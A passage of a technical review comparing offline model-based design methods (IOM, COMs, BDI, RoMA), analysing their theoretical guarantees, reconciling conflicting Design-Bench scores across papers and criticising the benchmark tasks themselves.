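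The same premises give a stronger guarantee without any surrogate. If the true score is a function of the features and changes by at most *C* per unit, the proposals' true average is at least *ȳ* − *C* disc. This is at least disc higher than any guarantee from the bound. The surrogate adds nothing to the guarantee because a limit on slope restricts how much the score can change with the features, but not whether it rises or falls. A proof of a gain would need some information about direction, such as Qian and colleagues' condition that the surrogate's slopes be close to the true ones.

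Qi and colleagues also give a version that compares the proposals with the best design in the dataset. Because the search maximises predicted score, one can argue that its final proposals should be predicted to do at least as well as that design, but the guarantee on their true score still subtracts the same (2*C* + 1) times the discrepancy. In Ant the best available design is 1.76 standard deviations above average. Proposals can match it in predicted score only if the discrepancy is at least 1.76/*C*, which leaves a guaranteed true score more than 1.76 standard deviations below average. That is more than 3.5 standard deviations below the best design, whereas a guarantee of average performance would be only 1.76 below it.

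IOM can still find better designs than those in its data, as any surrogate can when its gradient happens to point toward improvement, but the bound gives no reason to expect this.

### The error that remains after tuning λ

The proof ends by choosing *λ* to make its error terms as small as possible, and a constant error remains. One of the terms is proportional to 1/*λ*, and the inner training problem shows why such a term appears. Standardise the scores so that their variance is 1. A representation that gives every design the same features has a discrepancy of zero and a regression loss of 1. The trained solution has to do at least as well overall, so

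$$\text{regression loss}+\lambda\,\text{disc}\;\le\;1\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \text{disc}\;\le\;\frac1\lambda$$

Optimality guarantees nothing more about the discrepancy. With *C* = 1, *λ* must be at least 30 to ensure that the subtracted term, three times the discrepancy, is at most 0.1. At that weight, the same inequality allows a regression loss as high as 1, the loss of a surrogate that has learned nothing. A small *λ* favours a good fit but bounds the discrepancy only loosely.

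The guarantee includes sampling errors, which shrink as the dataset grows, and a constant that does not shrink. The guarantee is informative only if this constant is small compared with the improvement the designer wants. The constant depends on quantities that cannot be determined from the data, including how well one model can fit every candidate distribution.

### The discrepancy in the proof and the one in training

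The argument about slopes requires a distance that grows as the features move apart. IOM instead trains a least-squares discriminator, which Mao and colleagues link to the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions overlap. Either measure can be large while the other is small.

Suppose that 127 of the 128 particles have the same feature distribution as the data, and the last one lies 100 units away. The best discriminator's loss is 0.249, almost the 0.25 that indicates perfect invariance. With *C* = 1, the surrogate's prediction for the last particle can be 100 above those for the data, which would raise the average over all the particles by about 0.8. A designer would test that particle first because of its high prediction. The limits on the predicted gap in the previous section don't apply because they require predictions within each group to have a standard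 deviation of at most 1.

In the opposite case, every past design has a feature of 0 and every particle has a feature of 0.001. The discriminator separates them perfectly, so its loss is 0 and the penalty is at its maximum, even though the predictions differ by at most 0.001*C*, which is harmless.

A chi-squared penalty controls the Wasserstein distance only if the features stay within a bounded region. Otherwise, the subtracted term in the bound may not be small even when the discriminator loss is near 0.25.

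### A true gain becomes an error

Even setting the proof aside, the aim of invariance conflicts with the aim of design. When the features match exactly, the average prediction for the proposals equals the average for the data, however good the proposals really are. If the surrogate is right about the data and the proposals are better on average, it underestimates them by exactly their average improvement.

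Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proves the general form of this result. The paper concerns a model that predicts a number for people in two groups, with a rule that the predictions must have the same distribution in both groups. Write err for the mean absolute error in each group. Then

$$\text{err}_D+\text{err}_\mu\;\ge\;\big|\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]-\mathbb{E}_D[f]\big|$$

The bound requires only that the predictions have the same distribution in the two groups, which equal feature distributions guarantee. It holds for any training algorithm, even on data without noise, where a perfect predictor exists, and some problems attain it. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, and the score is the same function of the input, minus 1 in one group and plus 1 in the other. The gap between the groups is 2, and the best predictor has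 an error of 1 in each.

In design, the head trains only on past scores, so training shifts the error onto the proposals. If the head has no error on the data, its error on the proposals is the full gap of 2.

IOM only approximates invariance, and the result extends to that case with the slope limit from the bound. The average predictions can then differ by up to *C* times the discrepancy, so

$$\text{err}_D+\text{err}_\mu\;\ge\;\big|\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]-\mathbb{E}_D[f]\big|-C\,\text{disc}$$

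If the surrogate is accurate on proposals with a true gain of *g*, the discrepancy must be at least *g*/*C*. With a discrepancy that large, the bound cannot rule out a loss of more than *g*, so it cannot guarantee the gain.

Classification has a similar limit, which Zhao and colleagues proved first. It applies when each input belongs to one of two classes and the prediction depends on the input only through the features. Let *d*_Y be the Jensen–Shannon distance between the proportions of the classes in the two domains, and *d*_Z the same distance between the feature distributions. The Jensen–Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If *d*_Y is at least *d*_Z, then

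$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,(d_Y-d_Z)^2$$

Suppose that 10 per cent of past designs and 60 per cent of proposals count as good, and that the features match exactly. Then *d*_Y is 0.46, and the bound gives a minimum of 0.107 for the sum of the two error rates. The true minimum is higher because a classifier that uses matched features calls the same share of each group good, so its error rates add up to at least 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Zhao and colleagues say that their bound is not always the tightest. In their example with shifted inputs, half of each domain belongs to class 1, so the bound is 0 while the errors add up to 1. Under exact invariance, a change in the proportion of good designs therefore guarantees errors, but errors can also occur when the proportion stays the same.

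Their experiments show this in training. They used Ganin and Lempitsky's method to adapt digit classifiers between three collections of images whose class proportions differ. In all four pairs they plot, accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined, while accuracy on the source training images kept rising. A user who watched only source accuracy would have stopped too late. IOM's offline rule uses a similar signal, validation error on past designs, to choose the stopping point. However, it also filters on the discriminator loss, which those experiments did not do.

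*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) extends the classification bound and describes algorithms that learn invariant features and minimise source error as "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ". This is too strong for approximate invariance, where the penalty may remove irrelevant differences before it removes useful ones. But offline design is an extreme case of differing label distributions, because the purpose of the search is to change the distribution of scores.

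Other work finds similar limits under different conditions. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) describes the trade-off between accuracy and invariance for classification and regression. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020) uses a squared Wasserstein distance to measure how much squared error increases when predictions must have the same distribution in every group, for a model that may see which group an input belongs to. Telling IOM's head whether a design is a proposal would therefore not remove the added error if the distributions of its predictions still had to match.

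### Lost information and overlapping support

Exact matching demands more than a sound prediction needs. The support of a distribution is the region where it has any probability. A surrogate can be accurate on proposals if their features lie within the support of the data's features, even if the proportions are very different. The 2019 paper by Johansson and colleagues turns this into a bound with three parts:

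$$\varepsilon_T\;\le\;\text{reweighted source error}+M\times\text{support gap}+\eta$$

The reweighted source error gives more weight to past designs whose features are common among the proposals. The support gap is the extra share of proposals whose features are rare or absent in the data, and *M* is the largest possible loss. A user can estimate the reweighted error and the support gap. The last part, *η*, measures how much more the information the representation loses matters on the target than on the source, and nobody can estimate it without target scores.

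Suppose, for example, that 10 per cent of past designs have feature A and a score of 3, and the rest have feature B and a score of −⅓, so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Suppose also that every proposal has feature A. Because the data contain plenty of designs with feature A, the support gap is zero and the surrogate can predict 3 for every proposal. But IOM's discriminator loss is 0.045, so its penalty is close to the one for groups that do not overlap at all. IOM's objective therefore discourages proposals that all resemble the best past designs, even though a designer would want such proposals.

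The paper tested a similar situation on images. The source was the full set of handwritten digits and the target was the same set with some digits removed, so the source's support always covered the target's, and training on the source alone should do well. The domain-adversarial network did steadily worse as more digits were removed. When the target digits were also blended with photographs, adaptation helped at first, but as more digits were removed it became no better than training without it.

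Johansson and colleagues then kept the learned features, trained a new predictor on the target's true labels and recovered nearly the accuracy of a network trained entirely on the target. The features therefore still contained the information needed to predict the labels, but the predictor that fitted the source was wrong for the target. In design, matching designs to the wrong features can likewise make predictions wrong even when the representation has discarded little information. Fixing this requires true scores for the proposals, which an offline method doesn't have.

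An older result gives some support to the other side. Johansson and colleagues point out that colour digits blended with photographs have no overlap with plain grey digits, yet domain-adversarial training greatly improves accuracy on them. For that pair of domains, an invariant and predictive representation seems to exist, and training finds a fair approximation of it. The background of a photograph is irrelevant to which digit it shows, so removing it does no harm. Differences between proposed and past designs may be irrelevant too, but the search selects them because they raise the predicted score.

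### What IOM's design and later remedies can do

Qi and colleagues defend IOM by pointing out that it chooses its own target, so the search can avoid proposals so distant that the representation has to give up useful information. The toy problem partly supports this. The zigzag surrogate has a local peak at *x* = 2, so particles that start from the data would stop there and never reach the misranked designs at 4, 5 and 6, unless they had moved out earlier in training while the prediction was still rising. But they would also miss the true peak at *x* = 3, where the surrogate predicts only 5.

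The finite penalty weight is a second defence, because it leaves some room for predictions to differ. Choosing this weight requires a criterion that detects bad matching. But the offline rule can't distinguish the two representations in the table, because it combines validation error with the discriminator loss, and both are identical for the two.

One change to the penalty suggested in later domain adaptation papers is to match features separately for each outcome, so that inputs with the same label have the same feature distribution in both domains. The feature |*x* − 3| satisfies this in the toy problem, because the two designs that score 8 share the feature 1. The zigzag does not, because it gives them the features 2 and 0. A designer cannot check this, though, because doing so requires the proposals' true scores. If the surrogate's predictions were used instead, the zigzag would pass,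 because it predicts 8 wherever its feature is 2. A proposal that scores higher than every past design also has no past design with the same score to compare it with.

Johansson and colleagues recommend penalising a gap in support instead of a difference in distribution. They also recommend adding a reconstruction loss, which trains the representation so that another network can recover the original input from it. Neither needs scores for the proposals, so IOM could use both. A support penalty would remove the conflict for proposals that resemble the best past designs, but not for a design better than all of them. This is because a head fitted to past scores predicts at most about the best past score for features that occur in the data.

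The reconstruction loss also has a drawback. It would rule out the zigzag, which merges the designs 0 and 4, but it would also rule out |*x* − 3|, which merges 2 and 4 and is the representation that solves the toy problem. If every design can be recovered from a representation, that representation cannot make an unfamiliar design overlap with the data. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes the same trade-off for squared error, where reducing the discrepancy between features can raise the smallest combined error that any head achieves on both domains. Its full title also lists weights and inductive bias, meaning assumptions built into the model, as ingredients. Weights are limited by the same shortage of relevant past designs that limits autofocusing, so the method has to rely mostly on the assumptions. For a design task, these would have to come from knowledge of the problem, such as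 which properties of a robot or a molecule can affect its score.

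## Both methods compared with plain pessimism

COMs, IOM and BDI change different parts of the same calculation. COMs lowers the predicted scores of the designs that gradient ascent reaches. IOM changes the features used to make the predictions, so that those designs resemble past ones. BDI leaves the surrogate unchanged and changes the design until a model trained on that design also predicts the past scores.

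### One example for all three

Suppose that three numbers describe a design, and its true score is the first plus the second minus the third. The dataset holds two designs, (1, 0, 0) with a score of 1 and (−1, 0, 0) with a score of −1. A linear surrogate trained on them learns the correct weight of 1 for the first number. Its other two weights stay at their starting values, say 1 each, because the second and third numbers are zero in both designs.

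| Design | Properties | True score | Ordinary surrogate's prediction | COMs prediction | IOM prediction | BDI loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the data | (1.2, 0, 0) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 65.6 |
| Far and good | (1, 3, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 or −1 | 40.5 |
| Far and bad | (1, 0, 3) | −2 | 4 | 0.5 | −1 or 1 | 40.5 |

The ordinary surrogate predicts the good far design correctly and overrates the bad one by 6 points. In COMs, gradient ascent reaches both, and the penalty lowers the weights of the two untested properties without reducing accuracy on the data. If the average prediction for reached designs can exceed the average for the data by at most 0.5, both weights fall from 1 to −1/6. The model then predicts 0.5 for both far designs, and the near design ranks highest.

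For IOM, suppose that the representation is a single feature, a weighted sum of the three properties, and that the head outputs it unchanged. The feature is 1 for one past design and −1 for the other, so exact invariance requires it to be 1 for one far design and −1 for the other. The fit to the data is perfect either way, so which far design looks better depends on the starting weights. The near design still ranks first, but a laboratory that tests the two top-ranked designs has an even chance of testing the bad far design.

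BDI's kernel model gives no weight to properties that are absent from the data, so it predicts 1 for both far designs and 1.2 for the near one. All three predictions are well below the target of 10, and the backward mapping determines how the designs rank. A model trained only on (1, 3, 0) with a score of 10 has the weights (1, 3, 0), which reproduce both past scores exactly. A model trained only on the near design needs a weight of 8.33 on the first property, so it predicts 8.33 and −8.33 for the past designs. BDI therefore ranks both far designs above the near one, the reverse of COMs, but does not identify which far design is good.

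No method could reliably tell the good far design from the bad one using this dataset, because the dataset would be the same if the second and third properties swapped their effects. A method that picks the good design in one case would therefore pick the bad one in the other. COMs avoids the bad design by staying near the data, but it misses the 2.8 points that the good design would have added.

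The methods also differ when the search goes further along a property that the data cover. Suppose gradient ascent reaches (4, 0, 0). With the same cap, COMs cuts the weight of the first property from 1 to 0.125. Exact invariance has an even stronger effect, because a single proposal can match the features of two different past designs only if every feature is the same, and IOM would then predict 0 for everything. BDI does not discourage the search from going further, and its loss falls to 19.1 at (4, 0, 0) and to zero at (10, 0, 0).

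### The published scores

The example shows how the methods differ but not which one works better on real tasks. The table gives the normalised scores that Chen and colleagues and Qi and colleagues reported for the continuous Design-Bench tasks. Each entry is the best score among 128 designs, averaged over runs, with its spread between runs. Qi and colleagues give the spread as a standard deviation, while Chen and colleagues call it a standard error for the methods they ran themselves. RoMA, a method by Yu and colleagues, trains the surrogate to change smoothly with its input and then adjusts the surrogate around each design during the search.

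| Method | Reported by | Hopper | Ant | Superconductor | D'Kitty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDI | Chen and colleagues | 1.989 ± 0.050 | 0.962 ± 0.000 | 0.520 ± 0.005 | 0.941 ± 0.000 |
| COMs | Chen and colleagues | 1.224 ± 0.555 | 0.866 ± 0.050 | 0.487 ± 0.023 | 0.835 ± 0.039 |
| RoMA | Chen and colleagues | 1.849 ± 0.110 | 0.814 ± 0.051 | 0.476 ± 0.024 | 0.905 ± 0.018 |
| Gradient ascent | Chen and colleagues | 0.989 ± 0.362 | 0.764 ± 0.047 | 0.483 ± 0.027 | 0.888 ± 0.035 |
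| IOM | Qi and colleagues | 2.444 ± 0.080 | 0.977 ± 0.009 | 0.504 ± 0.040 | 0.949 ± 0.010 |
| IOM with conservatism | Qi and colleagues | 1.482 ± 0.650 | 0.966 ± 0.012 | 0.511 ± 0.037 | 0.940 ± 0.007 |
| COMs | Qi and colleagues | 2.056 ± 0.314 | 0.944 ± 0.016 | 0.439 ± 0.033 | 0.949 ± 0.015 |
| RoMA | Qi and colleagues | 1.867 ± 0.282 | 0.875 ± 0.013 | 0.562 ± 0.030 | 1.036 ± 0.042 |
| Gradient ascent | Qi and colleagues | 1.035 ± 0.482 | 0.293 ± 0.023 | 0.518 ± 0.024 | 0.874 ± 0.022 |

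In its own paper, BDI beats COMs, RoMA and plain gradient ascent on all four tasks. Chen and colleagues write that it achieves the best results on every task, which is true only because they count any result within one standard deviation of the highest as best. Kumar and Levine's inverse model has a slightly higher average than BDI on D'Kitty, at 0.942. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that repeatedly samples designs from a bell curve and refits the curve to the best of them, has the highest average on Ant, at 1.214. Its spread is 0.732, so some runs did far better than BDI and others far worse.

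IOM's results are more mixed. It clearly beats COMs on Superconductor, Ant and Hopper and ties on D'Kitty. But RoMA is ahead of IOM on Superconductor and D'Kitty, and even plain gradient ascent is slightly ahead on Superconductor. IOM also benefited from a penalty weight chosen with the benchmark's true scores, though Qi and colleagues say that earlier papers tuned their methods the same way.

Qi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that IOM significantly outperforms all earlier methods, based on the median and the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of all runs. For both IOM and COMs, the Superconductor runs are the lowest and the Hopper runs the highest. If the runs from all tasks are pooled, the middle half therefore comes mostly from Ant and D'Kitty, where IOM averages 0.963 and COMs 0.947. The interquartile mean then leaves out Hopper, IOM's biggest success. The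 comparison also omits RoMA, because Qi and colleagues could not find its individual runs.

A plain average over the four tasks has the opposite problem. IOM leads COMs by 1.219 to 1.097, and about 80 per cent of the lead comes from Hopper. Without Hopper, RoMA comes first with 0.824, followed by IOM with 0.810 and COMs with 0.777.

### The same baseline with two different scores

The two papers report different scores for the methods they both include. COMs scores 0.866 on Ant and 1.224 on Hopper according to Chen and colleagues, but 0.944 and 2.056 according to Qi and colleagues. Gradient ascent on Ant scores 0.764 in one paper and 0.293 in the other. This gap is ten times the larger of the two reported spreads, so chance differences between runs cannot explain it.

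The scores come from different experiments. Chen and colleagues ran the gradient-based methods themselves, using a six-layer network for each. Qi and colleagues copied the results for COMs and gradient ascent from Design-Bench, and the RoMA results from the RoMA paper. The two papers report the same scores to three decimal places for five other baselines, including CMA-ES, but only because both copied them from earlier publications.

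*Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) helps show which numbers are unusual. It compared 22 methods on five Design-Bench tasks, using two hidden layers for its own surrogate, as the COMs paper did. It reports 0.273 for gradient ascent on Ant, close to the figure in the IOM paper, and 0.949 for COMs on D'Kitty, the same as in the IOM paper and well above the 0.835 in the BDI paper. The deeper network is a plausible cause of the differences, since it seems to help plain ascent on Ant and hurt COMs on D'Kitty, but nobody has varied the depth alone.

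RoMA's D'Kitty score is 1.036 in its own paper, but other groups report much lower scores, with 0.905 in the BDI paper and 0.767 in the study by Tan and colleagues. RoMA's lead over IOM on that task may therefore not be real either.

Whether BDI beats pessimism depends on the source of the baseline scores. BDI beats COMs on all four tasks, by 0.765 on Hopper, when the COMs scores come from Chen and colleagues' runs. With the COMs scores that Qi and colleagues report, each method wins two tasks, and COMs leads by 0.008 on D'Kitty and 0.067 on Hopper. BDI and RoMA also win two tasks each when RoMA's scores come from its own paper.

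The substitution has the opposite effect for IOM, which would then beat every result that Chen and colleagues report for COMs, RoMA and gradient ascent on all four tasks.

The two papers cannot establish whether BDI or IOM is better. IOM's published score is higher than BDI's by 0.015 on Ant, 0.008 on D'Kitty and 0.455 on Hopper, and lower by 0.016 on Superconductor. The papers' scores for COMs, the same method in both, differ by 0.078 on Ant, 0.114 on D'Kitty, 0.832 on Hopper and 0.048 on Superconductor. The COMs differences are larger on all four tasks, so the differences between BDI and IOM could come entirely from how each group ran its experiments.

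### Why IOM might beat COMs

Qi and colleagues suspect that COMs distorts the surrogate more than IOM does. To test this, they compare the two methods on Ant and Hopper, using the best setting for each. IOM has a lower squared prediction error on the dataset. The surrogate's gradient at past designs has a larger average squared length under COMs, which means that COMs learns a less smooth function.

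This fits the way COMs works. A flexible network can satisfy both parts of the COMs penalty by forming a peak around each past design, but the steep slopes between the peaks give the search little information about where better designs are. A straight line cannot form peaks, so a stronger penalty flattened the surrogate in the toy problem instead.

The measurements are still weak evidence about the cause. The appendix defines the first quantity as the error on the training data, but the main text describes it as validation error and concludes that IOM generalises better. A low training error alone would not support that conclusion. Small gradients are not necessarily good either, because a surrogate that predicts the same score for every design has zero gradient.

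More seriously, a surrogate's prediction error is a poor guide to the quality of the designs it produces. Tan and colleagues trained five kinds of surrogate, including an ordinary one, COMs and IOM, eight times each. They measured each surrogate's squared error on high-scoring designs excluded from the training data, ran the search, and calculated the correlation between the ranking by error and the ranking by final score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the surrogate with the lower error always found the better design.

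| Task | Correlation of low error with final score | Correlation of correct ordering with final score |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.161 | 0.257 |
| D'Kitty | 0.243 | 0.503 |
| Superconductor | −0.116 | 0.101 |
| TF Bind 8 | −0.239 | 0.520 |
| TF Bind 10 | −0.573 | −0.087 |

The second measure records how well a surrogate picks out the best designs. For every *k*, it computes the share of the surrogate's top *k* designs that belong to the true top *k*, then averages these shares over all *k*. On every task, this measure predicts the final score better than the error does. However, it is hardly informative on Superconductor and TF Bind 10, so a good ordering of the excluded designs does not explain much there either.

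These tests measure error on unfamiliar designs, while Qi and colleagues report error on past designs, and the two could behave differently. But if even error on the designs the search reaches does not predict success, lower error on past designs is unlikely to be the main reason for IOM's advantage.

A more direct experiment adds pessimism to IOM through a second penalty that, as in COMs, raises the predictions for past designs relative to other designs. The scores on Superconductor, Ant and D'Kitty change by at most 0.011, but on Hopper the score falls from 2.444 to 1.482 and the spread grows from 0.080 to 0.650.

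Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that invariance makes conservatism unnecessary. They add that invariance will not always be better, but leave open when it should be. On Hopper, the combination also scores below the 2.056 they list for COMs alone, so it does worse there than either method alone. The large spread suggests that some runs succeeded and others failed. Two penalties may be harder to balance than one, especially because Qi and colleagues concede that the variant is as sensitive to the invariance weight as IOM.

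They also tested a different form of pessimism, a baseline that fits a Gaussian process and searches for the design with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the prediction minus an allowance for its uncertainty. Unlike BDI's backward loss, this baseline directly penalises features that no past design has. It scored 0.765 on Ant, 0.871 on D'Kitty and 1.736 on Hopper, below IOM on all three, and the paper gives no result for Superconductor. So a sounder measure of risk was not enough to find better designs. The Gaussian process may have predicted poorly with its fixed kernel, or the allowance may have been too large.

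### What later comparisons found

The table by Tan and colleagues reports results for both methods on five tasks, including two DNA tasks that add to the earlier results for IOM. Qian and colleagues also include both in their September 2026 comparison of 25 methods. The last two columns give ranks averaged over the five tasks, where lower is better.

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF Bind 8 | TF Bind 10 | Rank of 22 (2024) | Rank of 25 (2026) |
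|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDI | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.508 | 0.973 | 0.658 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| COMs | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| IOM | 0.889 | 0.928 | 0.491 | 0.925 | 0.628 | 13.1 | 14.1 |
| RoMA | 0.430 | 0.767 | 0.494 | 0.665 | 0.553 | 18.3 | 20.1 |

BDI still outperforms several methods published after it. It came third in the 2024 table, behind two versions of the ranking method that Tan and colleagues were proposing, and third again in the 2026 table, behind that method and the new one by Qian and colleagues. It beats COMs on four of the five tasks. The margins on Ant and Superconductor are several times their standard error, but those on the DNA tasks could be noise.

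IOM does much worse than in its own paper. COMs beats it on four of the five tasks, and IOM's score on Ant falls from 0.977 to 0.889. Part of the drop may come from no longer using true scores to choose the penalty weight, and differences in software or search settings may also contribute. Qi and colleagues reported that IOM loses less performance than COMs when users must choose settings without true scores, so one would have expected its scores to drop less than those of COMs when other researchers ran both methods.

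Gradient ascent has a better rank than IOM, but ranks don't reflect the size of the differences. IOM scores about 0.02 lower than gradient ascent on Superconductor and TF Bind 10 and 0.044 lower on TF Bind 8, but 0.616 higher on Ant. Its average score over the five tasks is 0.772, close to the 0.784 for COMs and well above the 0.650 for gradient ascent, which applies no correction.

The table also omits Hopper, IOM's strongest task. Tan and colleagues followed other recent papers in leaving out Hopper and two other Design-Bench tasks, and Qian and colleagues used the same five tasks. The Hopper scores of 2.444 for IOM and 1.989 for BDI therefore still rest on the original papers. The IOM paper doesn't include the DNA tasks, so nobody has shown that its settings suit discrete designs.

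Qian and colleagues took the 2026 table's rows for BDI, IOM, COMs, RoMA and gradient ascent from the 2024 study, so the table is not a second test of these methods. Their ranks changed only because the set of methods being compared changed. The two groups also share three authors. In the ManGO comparison, Zhou and colleagues report BDI scores that match the 2024 row to the last digit on all five tasks, so all three tables probably use a single set of measurements.

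Scores can change when a method is run again. Qian and colleagues re-ran the 2024 ranking method with its published code and obtained 0.920 on Ant, while the original paper gives 0.949 for one version and 0.940 for the other. The repeat scored 0.02 to 0.03 lower even though the group includes the method's own authors. That difference is about as large as the gap between IOM and COMs on the same task.

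On synthetic functions with several objectives, outside Design-Bench, IOM did better than COMs on average, but one function accounted for most of COMs' poor result.

### Faults in the benchmark

The small differences between methods matter less if the tasks measure the wrong thing. Kim and colleagues' 2025 review criticises the use of trained models as oracles, the source of true scores. Of the five tasks in the later comparisons, this criticism applies directly only to Superconductor, whose oracle is a random forest fitted to the full dataset.

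The Superconductor oracle is a random forest, which predicts by averaging the recorded scores of similar examples, so its prediction can never exceed the highest recorded score. A material better than every known superconductor would get a normalised score of at most 1. The task therefore cannot reward the most valuable result of offline design, a design far from the data that beats everything on record. COMs is meant to avoid such designs, and the task does not penalise it for doing so. In the 2024 table, plain gradient ascent also beats BDI, IOM and COMs on Superconductor, so the task offers little evidence that any of their corrections helps.

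TF Bind 8 has exact scores, but beating the dataset is easy there. The dataset contains the worse-scoring half of all possible sequences, with a top score of 0.439. Every withheld sequence scores at least that much, so about 64 of 128 sequences drawn at random would match or beat the dataset's best without any surrogate. Only comparisons between methods near the top of the scale are informative on this task, and there BDI's 0.973 is barely distinguishable from gradient ascent's 0.969.

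Scores on D'Kitty fall in too narrow a range for ranks to separate the methods reliably. In the 2026 table, eleven methods have a higher average than BDI. Six of them lead by 0.008 or less, and for five of those six the standard deviation between runs is larger than 0.008. Ranking twelfth on this task lowers BDI's overall standing, even though its score is almost the same as those of the methods just above it.

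Scores differ more between methods on Ant, ranging from below 0.1 to 1.7, but the highest scores are erratic. CMA-ES, which has no protection against a surrogate's errors, again has the highest average in the later tables, 1.712 with a spread of 0.754. Chen and colleagues attribute the very different results of CMA-ES on the two robot tasks to Ant being simpler and much more sensitive to the starting point. Both tasks also score a body together with a fixed controller, so a body that would walk well under a controller trained for it can score poorly because the fixed one cannot handle it.

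Hopper is the hardest task to interpret. A design's score is the reward from a single run of the simulated robot, so luck could affect it. No designs are withheld, so any score above 1 is higher than every recorded score, and the averages in the two original papers range from about 0 to 2.4. Spreads of 0.3 to 0.6 are common, so five or eight runs per method are too few to separate most methods. IOM's spread is only 0.080, so its high score is unlikely to come from one lucky run. But most of the evidence that IOM is better than pessimism comes from this task, which the later comparisons leave out.
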